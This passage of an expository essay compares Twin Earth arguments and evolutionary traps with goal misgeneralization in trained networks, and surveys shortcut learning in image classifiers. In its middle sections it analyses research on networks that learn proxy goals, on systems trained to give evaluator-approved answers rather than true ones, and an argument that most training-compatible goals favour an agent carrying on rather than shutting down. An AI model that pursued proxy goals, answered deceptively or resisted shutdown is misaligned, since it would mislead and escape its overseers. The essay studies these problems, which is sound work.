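Judgments about kinds also depend on who is asked. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, compared Italian chemists with laypeople on tasks that included judging which sentences about water sound acceptable. Chemical composition mattered more to the chemists. The study built on 1994 work by the psychologist Barbara Malt, whose participants estimated that tea was 91% H2O and salt water 83%, yet would call only the salt water "water". Mazzuca and colleagues also describe a ten-country study in which Indian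 and Indonesian participants relied less than Americans on hidden structure when judging water, but more when judging a story about lemons that came to resemble oranges. Better-educated participants relied more on hidden structure, especially for water.

These disagreements matter less to how common twins are than they might seem to. In the first experiment, 79% of participants said the liquid was not water, either in one sense or outright. For gold the figure was 94%. On the rival view, that essence is the only standard, the liquid is simply not water. On either account, most people have a concept for which twins are possible. The two-standards view changes how often they use it. People filling a paddling pool may be thinking of water in the sense that also covers XYZ, in which case there is no difference between them and their twins for a psychologist to worry about. Most everyday thoughts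 about water are probably more like this than like a chemist's, which favours Fodor.

### Bottles, roads and plastic

Animals have fewer protections, and biologists have documented many cases in which these fail. An evolutionary trap arises when a rapid change in the environment makes an animal's response to a once reliable cue harmful. National Geographic (2013) introduced the idea with a photograph of a Cuban tree frog glowing from within because it had tried to eat a Christmas light.

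The best-known trap involves an Australian jewel beetle. The males fly in search of the flightless females, which are large, brown and covered in small bumps. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported finding males trying to mate with "stubbies", short brown beer bottles that people had thrown away. When they put out bottles as a test, two had attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all. According to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), the males stayed until the researchers removed them, and one held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so the beer was not the attraction. Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* recounts that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no males, so the beetles were not just mounting any glass they found.

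The test was simple, and six beetles are too few to yield a rate, but it shows clearly why the mechanism failed. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) list the cues as size, colour and bumpy texture. These were enough as long as nothing else in the bush was large, shiny brown and bumpy, so there was no selection pressure for a fourth cue. Then a factory made thousands of bottles with all three. The beetle can't learn from the bottle that he has made a mistake, and he can't ask an expert.

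Aquatic insects are more easily fooled, because many of them rely on a single cue. Light reflected from a flat water surface is horizontally polarized, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly horizontally, and for most of the insects' history little besides water produced much of it. Robertson et al. (2017) explain that asphalt, dark glass and solar panels polarize a larger fraction of the light they reflect than water does. Insects therefore prefer to lay their eggs on these surfaces even when a river is close by, and the eggs die. Mayflies following a stream may turn off at a bridge and continue along the road.

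That preference makes the insects an imperfect example of twins, because Putnam's liquids were indistinguishable, while an insect that prefers asphalt to water responds differently to the two. In *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap*, Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades distinguish equal-preference traps, in which an animal can't tell a poor option from a good one, from severe traps, in which it prefers the poor one. Equal-preference traps are close to Putnam's story. In a severe trap, the cue also no longer reliably indicates what it used to, but the look-alike exaggerates the original rather than matching it. Some traps may not involve resemblance. *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* allows for hidden preferences, in which an animal responds to an entirely new signal that its ancestors never had occasion to ignore.

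Plastic eating is the best evidence of how widespread traps are. Santos and colleagues found published records of at least 1,565 species eating plastic, 1,288 of them marine, and more than half of all vertebrate orders include at least one such species. They explain this by a trade-off between going hungry from rejecting too much and being poisoned from accepting too much. Each animal therefore has a threshold for how closely something must resemble food before it will eat it. Hunger lowers the threshold. Animals with broad diets already have lower thresholds, and a third of the land species recorded eating plastic scavenge at least some of the time. On this account, natural selection would not remove all such mistakes, because avoiding them all would mean missing meals.

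But the figure of 1,565 doesn't measure how often animals make this mistake. Biologists have described well over a million animal species and have checked the stomachs of only a small fraction of them. Some species on the list are filter feeders, which take in whatever is the right size, so they can hardly be said to mistake it for something else. A species can also be on the list because of a few individuals. The figure does show that a single new kind of look-alike can fool very different animals within a few decades.

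Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, reviewed many kinds of cases and described traps as increasingly common. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, repeated the judgment. It rests on a growing collection of examples, and such collections favour failures because few biologists write papers about animals that avoided a trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes some animals that respond well to a new situation from the start and others that learn to escape a trap. Animals also make the opposite mistake and avoid new things that would have benefited them.

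### Mimics and a chemist's mistake

Natural selection also produces look-alikes. Many hoverflies have the black and yellow bands of a wasp but no sting, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps tend to avoid these flies too. The flies that look most like wasps therefore survive best and pass on their looks. This undermines the calculation about independent cues, because selection acts on the same features that birds use to recognize wasps and can match them one after another, even though an insect would be very unlikely to match several of them by chance.

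Mimicry tends to limit itself. The more flies there are for each wasp, the more often a bird that tries a banded insect gets a good meal, and the less the bands protect either insect. So a bird may meet few convincing mimics. But these encounters follow a pattern, and a biologist who knows where the wasps live can predict where the disguise will work. Fodor requires exceptions to be both infrequent and unsystematic, and mimicry can satisfy the first condition while violating the second.

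Human experts also confuse kinds that look alike. In 1801 the English chemist Charles Hatchett found a new element in a mineral from Connecticut and named it columbium. A year later Anders Ekeberg, in Sweden, found another and named it tantalum. The two are chemically very similar and usually occur in the same ores. In 1809 William Hyde Wollaston, one of the best analytical chemists of the time, compared their oxides and decided that they were the same element, although one oxide was much denser than the other. Chemists largely accepted this until the 1840s, when Heinrich Rose showed that the ores contained a second element, which he called niobium, the name it has today.

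For more than thirty years, deference to experts made matters worse, because anyone who asked a chemist got the wrong answer. Wollaston had a test that separated the two elements, but he explained the result away. Chemists eventually found the mistake because they assumed that the ore had a hidden nature, which the name "tantalum" didn't settle, and so they kept analysing it. Since both elements had been in the ores from the beginning, this was a case of indiscriminable kinds more than of twins. Many of the well-known confusions are like this, because kinds that are hard to tell apart often occur together. Similar things tend to form or live in similar conditions, and people who meet both kinds from the start are not in Oscar's position.

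### The minds that Fodor's claim fits

Fodor's claim is most plausible for adults thinking about natural kinds in a society with laboratories. Most of them could go for years without mistaking one natural kind for another in a way that affected what they did. If a look-alike appeared in the shops, somebody would probably test it, and within a few years most people would have a separate word for it, so a psychologist who describes their beliefs in terms of broad content will seldom go wrong.

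Even here, one sort of exception is systematic, because people make look-alikes to deceive others, for much the same reason that hoverflies have stripes. Fake gemstones and counterfeit medicines turn up wherever the real thing is expensive and hard to test.

Human appetites are less reliable than human concepts. Sweetness used to be a good sign of ripe fruit, and *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* treats food sweetened with refined sugar as an exaggerated version of what our ancestors' tastes responded to. People who drink lemonade know from labels and general knowledge that it isn't fruit, but they crave it much as they would if they thought it was. Biologists have mostly used the language of traps for other species, as *Evolution of the polycrisis* observes, so there is little research on how many human wants are like this. The beetle's problem also concerned a goal, and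 goals may go wrong more easily than beliefs, since correcting a belief about an object doesn't always change how attractive it is.

For animals that rely on a few cues, the claim holds only while their surroundings stay much as they were when the cues evolved. Once roads and bottles arrive, the failures have a common cause and are predictable from the cue. Nobody knows what share of an animal's concepts or goals these failures affect, and it may be small. But they must happen often to a mayfly that lives beside a road, because finding water to lay eggs in is most of what an adult mayfly has to do.

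People tell kinds apart better than beetles do largely because they can rely on assay offices, reference books and other people's training, and not mainly because they have better brains. Without these aids, a person looking at two green stones has only a handful of cues and no way of knowing whether they are enough to tell if the stones are the same kind.

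## Why training can leave a network's goal undetermined

A network in training is much like someone comparing two green stones with only a few cues. If two things always occur together in the training data, the data don't favour responding to one over the other. Engineers can be more exact about this than psychologists because they know every step of a network's training and can repeat it.

### The mouse and the cheese

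Researchers often study the problem with a simulated mouse. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a maze of 13 by 13 squares, some of them walls, with a piece of cheese on one square. At each step, a network receives a map of the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. If the mouse reaches the cheese, the network gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 128 steps with no reward. Rewards lose a little value with each step, so shorter routes score higher.

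In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the network starts by moving the mouse roughly at random, and the training program keeps adjusting the network's numbers, called weights, to make rewarded moves more likely. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each step from one situation to the next, called a transition.

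Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner of every training maze. The walls and the mouse's starting square vary, so the network has to learn to find a route. The designers' intended goal is to reach the cheese, but reaching the corner is a proxy goal that requires exactly the same moves in these mazes.

### Two runs with the same weights

Suppose two teams each train such a mouse. The cheese team's program gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, and the corner team's gives a reward of 1 when the mouse first steps into the top-left corner. Everything else is the same, including the seed, a number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices. The two teams will end up with identical networks, for the following reasons.

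1. Both networks start with the same random weights, because the seed is the same.
2. Networks with the same weights give the same probabilities to each move. The seed also fixes the mazes and the random draws, so both mice take the same steps through the same mazes.
3. The two reward functions agree on all of these steps. A mouse that steps into the corner has also reached the cheese, so both programs pay 1, and for any other step both pay nothing.
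4. The training program works out how to change the weights from the steps taken and the rewards received. These are the same for both teams, so the change is the same.
5. Both networks therefore start the next round with the same weights, and the argument repeats until training ends.

Step 4 depends on how the training program uses rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give the standard formula. In simplified form, each update adds to the weights a small multiple of

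the average over episodes of Σₜ (reward received from step t onwards) × ∇ log π(move at step t)

Here π is the probability the network assigned to the move it made, and ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that probability fastest. The reward function enters the formula only through the rewards received, not through the rewards it would have given for other moves or in other mazes. More elaborate methods also use an estimate of future rewards, but the network usually learns this estimate from the rewards received too.

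The derivation holds only under several conditions. The mouse must never collect cheese outside the corner, because the two programs would then give different rewards and the weights would usually differ from then on. The training program must use only the rewards themselves and not, for example, the reward function's code. The calculations must be exactly repeatable, which takes some care because graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order on each run and so round them differently. Neither team may intervene because of something it learned elsewhere, such as from a test with the cheese moved. Engineers can meet all these conditions deliberately, though two teams would be very unlikely to do so by accident.

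Designers can therefore train two networks for different goals and end up with exact duplicates, which nobody can do with people. Whether the duplicates have different goals depends on what gives a network's states their content, and the derivation doesn't settle that. In a maze with the cheese away from the corner, both networks will make the same moves. Unless those moves are best for both goals, at least one network will fail to do what its designers wanted, and more training on the original mazes can't fix that.

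The argument also applies to networks that sort pictures. In the mango example, "ripe" and "on a red cloth" are correct labels for the same photographs, as long as no unripe mango lies on a red cloth. A team that trains a network to detect ripeness will get the same weights as a team that trains one to detect the cloth.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the goals that training leaves open the "training-compatible goal set". This set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes reward functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end.

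Someone who watches only the finished mouse has a similar difficulty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the routes an optimal policy takes leave the reward almost unconstrained in places the policy could reach but doesn't visit, except that no reward there can be large enough to make a detour worthwhile. An untrained network, however, moves at random and probably enters most of the squares within reach, so two reward functions that give identical weights would have to agree almost everywhere in the training mazes. They can differ freely in mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

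### One maze in a hundred

Real training data are rarely so uniform, and the cheese might occasionally be elsewhere. To deal with such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels. A level is a particular maze, including its walls, starting square and cheese.

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal.

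Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and so are levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because no policy can score anything there. A level where the cheese blocks the only path to the corner is distinguishing, even though a mouse that headed for the corner would run into the cheese. The episode ends at the cheese, so no policy can reach the corner, and a policy of standing still does as well on the proxy goal as any other. The full term is "possibly" distinguishing because only some of the policies that are best for the proxy goal need to do badly at getting the cheese.

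A fraction α of training levels are C-distinguishing. In deployment, when the designers put the network to use, a larger fraction β of levels are C-distinguishing. All other levels in both stages are non-distinguishing. Similarly, the seabird meets little plastic at home and a lot elsewhere.

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average score on the training levels, where scores run from 0 to 1. Since training rarely finds the best policy, the theorem allows it to end with any policy whose average is within a tolerance ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, one of these policies is perfect for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than β × C short of the best possible average on the intended goal.

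Suppose that 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and C is 0.6. Consider a policy that takes the mouse to the corner and keeps it there.

- **In training**, it does as well as any policy on 99% of levels. On the other 1% it can lose at most the whole score of 1, so its average loss is at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. This is within the tolerance, so training could end with this policy.
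- **In deployment**, it loses more than 0.6 on 90% of levels, so its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the best policy averaged 0.8, this one would average less than 0.26.

The condition on α is sufficient but not necessary. If 3% of training levels were distinguishing and the policy lost 0.65 on each, its average training loss would be 0.0195, which is still within the tolerance, although the theorem would no longer apply. When α is zero, the theorem holds even with zero tolerance. Perfect training can then still produce a policy that pursues the corner, as one would expect from the two teams' identical networks.

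### Training against the worst case

Theorem 2 concerns a different way of training. A policy's regret on a level is how far its score falls below the best possible score. An adversary, usually a second program, searches for the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and training then tries to reduce the regret on those levels. If a mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary will keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the policy changes.

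The theorem is that any policy within ε of the best possible result against such an adversary is also within ε of the best possible average on the intended goal in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. With ε = 0.02, the loss in deployment is at most 0.02, compared with more than 0.54 in the earlier example. This holds because a policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret on any of them, so the best possible result against the adversary is zero regret. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment.

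If the adversary minimised the score instead of maximising regret, it could choose mazes in which the mouse can't reach the cheese, and these would teach the network nothing. Regret in such mazes is zero, so maximising regret doesn't favour them.

The designers don't have to know what the proxy goal is, but they must be able to train on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct on those levels. If every level they can produce has the cheese in the corner, the adversary can't select one that separates the two goals. The theorem also assumes that the adversary finds the worst case, though if it falls slightly short, the guarantee weakens only in proportion. In practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that existing versions of the method helped but did not always work.

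A further assumption is that the policy can tell which level it is in. Suppose that two mazes, like the indiscriminable kinds in Twin-Earth cases, look the same to the network but have the cheese in different places. No policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee may weaken.

### Honest answers and approved answers

Designers can always move the cheese, but they have no such option in a case that Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) discuss in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The question is how one could train an AI system to report what it believes, including about matters its trainers can't check.

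One example is a system trained to classify code as correct or incorrect. Suppose a human engineer labels the training examples and makes no mistakes. The system might learn to predict whether code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies give the right answer on every training example, but they give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

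Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in all the conditions available for training, exactly the same policies are best for both. The mouse's training is ambiguous when the cheese is always in the corner. Ambiguity is a weaker condition than the one used to derive identical weights. If one program gave a reward of 2 for the cheese and another gave a reward of 1, the same policies would be best for both, but the updates would generally differ in size, so the two networks would not be duplicates.

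Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about any training method that might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. Suppose that the training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, and that in some new situation everything that is best for the other goal is very bad for the intended one. An agent that perfectly pursues the other goal everywhere also performs perfectly in training, so the method might produce it, and it will do very badly at the intended goal in the new situation. When they apply this to honesty, the intended goal is to give true answers and the other goal is to give answers the evaluator would approve.

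The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, and "impossibility" is a strong word for it. It rules out only certainty, and only for methods that are "indifferent" between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method could produce either agent. The lemma would not apply to a developer who had good evidence that training favours honest agents.

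The application to honesty is more worrying than the lemma itself, because Theorem 2 can't help with it. The cases that distinguish the two goals are the ones the evaluator gets wrong, so nobody can supply the correct reward there. The problem is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if those mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every agent that performs perfectly will give the evaluator's answer instead of the true one, so training favours the wrong goal.

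### Knowing how the world works

One might hope that a sufficiently capable network would work out what its designers wanted. A network that copes with many new situations presumably understands something about how the world works, and Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider agents that do well under a very large set of changes to their environment when told what has changed. From such an agent's choices, one can reconstruct a model of what causes what among all the factors that affect its success. The model is exact if the choices are always the best possible, and its errors are correspondingly small if the choices fall slightly short of that.

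The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying one needlessly is just as bad as getting wet. It should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. Now suppose the agent learns that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, where p is the chance of rain it expects without the machine. Its behaviour therefore reveals that p is 0.375.

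But this calculation depends on the agent's goal. If the agent minded carrying the umbrella more, and took it only when the chance of rain was above 70%, the same switch at 0.2 would give p = 0.625. Richens and Everitt assume throughout that the agent's goal is known. The theorem derives a model of the world from the agent's goals and behaviour, so it can't also establish the goals.

Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any goal that depends on the factors in the model. A mouse whose network had a perfect model of mazes could therefore use it to get to the cheese or to the corner. Perhaps an agent that does well at reaching cheese under every change must have cheese as its goal, but the theorem assumes that such an agent exists, and the difficulty was to explain why training would produce one. The theorem also doesn't strictly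 apply to the mouse, because it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the surroundings that determine its success, and the mouse's moves change where it is. They expected that it could be extended to tasks like the mouse's.

### What breaks a tie

When two goals fit the training equally well, something other than the reward has to decide between them. One candidate is simplicity. Elliott and colleagues studied an idealised learner that weighs how well a policy performs against how complex it is. Roughly, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

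nG + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes so far, G is the policy's average regret, and λ measures its complexity. A policy has a low λ, roughly speaking, if it still works when the weights are only approximately right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going to the corner has a complexity of 10 and going to the cheese has a complexity of 40, since the network must first find the cheese on the map. If 5% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere and the corner policy loses the whole reward there, its regret is 0.05. The learner will favour the corner policy for roughly the first 5,100 episodes and the cheese policy after that. If the cheese is always in the corner, the corner policy has zero regret, as Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. The cheese policy also has zero regret, so the learner will favour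 the simpler corner policy however long training lasts.

Real training only resembles this idealised learner, though in a small experiment the mouse did learn to head towards the corner before it learned to go straight to the cheese. How simple a goal is also depends on the network. For a network designed to recognise objects wherever they appear, "cheese" might be simpler than "top left".

Which feature a network comes to rely on also depends on how easy each one is to learn. Once the network earns nearly the full reward by relying on one feature, little error remains to drive it to learn another, so the feature it learns first has an advantage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to fetch coloured shapes and found that shape usually influenced what the networks later pursued more than colour did.

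The order of training can have a lasting effect too. Brown and Young trained some of their networks on one object and then on another. The preferences learned in the first stage often persisted through the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, swapping the stages could change the final preferences significantly. A mouse that first learned to find cheese anywhere might therefore still pursue cheese after long training in mazes with the cheese in the corner, while a mouse trained only in those mazes might not.

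When a network is already heavily trained, as a language model is, the result of further training also depends on what the network tends to do at the start. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a toy policy and a fixed reward. A trait that the reward doesn't measure can still spread, depending on how common it is at first and how closely it correlates with what the reward does measure. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about another toy model, suggests that when training is varied, a general strategy of looking for whatever earns reward can spread even if it is rare at first, because it gets reinforced in every task and not just one, as a task-specific habit would be.

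None of this would distinguish the cheese team's network from the corner team's. The two networks have the same design, seed and training history, so any factor that favors one goal over the other favors the same goal in both.

### From possible to frequent

These results prove that such cases are possible, not that they are common. Theorem 1 shows that some policy within the tolerance pursues the corner, but other policies within it pursue the cheese, and these score slightly higher if training includes any levels that distinguish the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they are describing a possibility, not modelling which policies training tends to find.

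Finite training always leaves some rival goal open. For example, it cannot rule out the goal of reaching the cheese until some date after training ends and the corner from then on. Nobody expects a network to learn that goal, and people's experience has the same limits, since no carver's experience rules out every strange interpretation of "jade". The cases that matter are those with a rival goal that training might realistically produce. Estimating how common these are would require knowing how often designers' data leave such a rival open and how often training then produces it.

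Krakovna and Kramar get a frequency by assuming an answer to the second of these questions, namely that training picks a goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely. They then consider an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. For any compatible goal that makes shutting down best, they swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent could keep returning to. The swap affects no reward from training, so the new goal is also compatible, but it makes carrying on best. If there are n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutting down. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals favour carrying on.

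The result needs several other assumptions, for example that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. But the 90% comes mainly from counting all goals equally. If training favours simple goals, or goals that resemble earlier ones, the true figure could be much higher or lower. Fodor accepted that twins are possible and claimed only that they are rare, so a proof that they are possible can't refute him. Finding out how often networks learn the wrong goal requires training them and testing them in situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour.

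## Shortcuts in image classifiers and language models

Most tests of this kind have used networks that classify pictures, since an experimenter can photograph or paste together a scene that separates two features that usually occur together. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures reported separately were symptoms of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the experimenters changed the positions. It could have classified the training pictures just as well by shape, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

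Animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats barely see colour.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently in use. Changing only the random seed could be enough to produce such networks. Unlike two mice trained with the same seed and the same rewards, which end up identical, these networks differed inside but did equally well on every test that their designers would normally run.

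### How a background replaces a bird

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

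A classifier that ignored the bird and went by the background would be right on 95% of pictures with this mix, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. A classifier that recognised the birds could score 100%, so it may seem odd that training would favour the background.

One reason is that a background is easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning roughly how easily a network can extract it, and shows that availability can outweigh prediction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an exact condition for an idealised network. Let *s* be the strength of the spurious feature, *c* the strength of the intended one, and α the share of examples in which the two agree. At the start of training, the network learns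 the spurious feature faster if and only if

s × (2α − 1) > c

In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the bracket equals 0.9, and early in training the network learns the background faster than the bird if the background is 12% stronger. If the two agreed in only 60% of pictures, the background would have to be more than five times as strong, and if they agreed in half, no background would be strong enough.

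*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a second proof, for a case where the intended rule is of a harder kind. The correct label depends on whether exactly one of two things is present, while the spurious feature predicts the label directly. When the spurious feature is present, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn the intended rule is no longer enough.

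The early lead matters because it removes the error from which the network would have learned about birds. Under the usual classifier loss, each picture pushes on the network in proportion to the probability it gives to the wrong answer. Before the network has learned anything, that probability is about 0.5 for every picture, so the total push towards recognising birds is 4,795 × 0.5, or about 2,400. Suppose the network has then learned the background and gives 95% probability to the answer it suggests.

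- About 4,555 pictures have the usual background. Each pushes with a strength of 0.05, which comes to 228.
- About 240 pictures have the unusual one. Each pushes with a strength of 0.95, which also comes to 228.

The total push towards recognising birds has fallen to 456, less than a fifth of what it was. The usual pictures push the network to rely on the background and the unusual ones push equally hard against it, so the two amounts cancel. Without the unusual pictures, the network could become almost certain and the push would shrink to nearly nothing. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change to the training data can cause this effect. Shifting some training points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the two classes, made a network ignore one of its two features. Longer training and the usual remedies made no difference.

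The Waterbirds network did better than the background rule but still relied on it. It classified all its training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%. The network was evidently large enough to fit the exceptions one by one without learning a rule that covered new ones. The average is still high because it is weighted by the training mix, in which waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of pictures, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

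Sagawa and colleagues also tested models on two datasets in which nobody had planted the correlation. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words like "never" and "nothing", so those words predict a contradiction.

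| Dataset | Spurious feature | Training examples | In the smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group after special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Sex, when judging hair colour | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negative words | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

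The last column shows the results when the researchers trained for the worst-off group and stopped before the network could fit every example. The gains are large, but the method needs every training example to be labeled for the spurious feature, so someone must already know about the shortcut. Such repairs may also be narrow. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare groups in a benchmark of this kind, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 35%.

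A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned a good deal about the birds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained only a trained network's last layer, which weights the features extracted by the earlier layers. This was enough to match the best methods available. The earlier layers had learned the intended feature, sometimes even when the training data had no exceptions to the spurious correlation, but the last layer had given it too little weight. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) confirmed this on a range of problems. *Freeze then Train* (2022) found that the intended feature has to be much less noisy than the spurious one for this to work. So the star-and-moon example, in which the network has learned only the shortcut, is too simple a picture of many larger networks,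 which have learned both features but rely on the wrong one.

### Searching a standard dataset

The shortcut in Waterbirds was put there deliberately, so the dataset can't show how often shortcuts arise on their own. ImageNet is more useful for this because it is a large collection of ordinary photographs, in 1,000 classes, that researchers have used for years to train and compare classifiers. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all the classes for "harmful" spurious features, meaning features that are enough by themselves to make the network name the class when the object isn't there.

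For each class, they identified the main components of variation in the network's response to the training photographs. For each of the ten most promising components, they then generated a picture that activated it, starting from plain grey. A person compared these pictures with the training photographs that activated the component most. If a component for "hummingbird" produced a bird feeder and no bird, for example, the person listed it. Checking all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes. An earlier search by other researchers, with a looser criterion, had found 630 spurious features in 357 classes.

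The researchers confirmed examples with real photographs. Four different networks all labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled them as hummingbirds, though "bee" is one of the classes. Feeders are clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs. But they appear with no other class in training, so no training photograph contradicts treating a feeder as a hummingbird, and doing so does not lower ordinary test accuracy.

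This comes closest to the kind of count proposed for minds, which is the share of concepts for which the real thing and a look-alike coincide during learning but differ elsewhere. The share is 23% of classes on the strict criterion and 36% on the loose one. Neither figure gives the chance of a mistake on a given photograph, which depends on how often people photograph the look-alike without the real thing, such as an empty feeder.

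Neuhaus and colleagues also tested whether more data helps, using 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how well each network separated these photographs from real members of the class, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.80 and 0.88. Those first trained on a version of ImageNet with many more classes, including bird feeders, scored between 0.89 and 0.92. Networks first trained on around two billion images from the web did no better than that. A separate label for the feeder seems to have helped more than a larger number of pictures. The researchers had picked photographs that at least two of four networks got wrong, so the scores are useful for comparing networks but not for estimating their error rates.

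### X-rays from another hospital

Hospitals provide a natural test because engineers often train a system on images from one hospital and try it at another. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the system scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on patients from the third. In the training data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the National Institutes of Health X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave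 an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify which of these two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

That makes the shortcut available but doesn't prove that the network used it, though a further experiment comes close. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well at a third hospital as at those two. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose at those two hospitals but not at the third. The size of the drop is less certain than its cause, because the third hospital had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. In the main study, only three of the five comparisons between the hospitals a network was trained on and other hospitals showed a clear drop.

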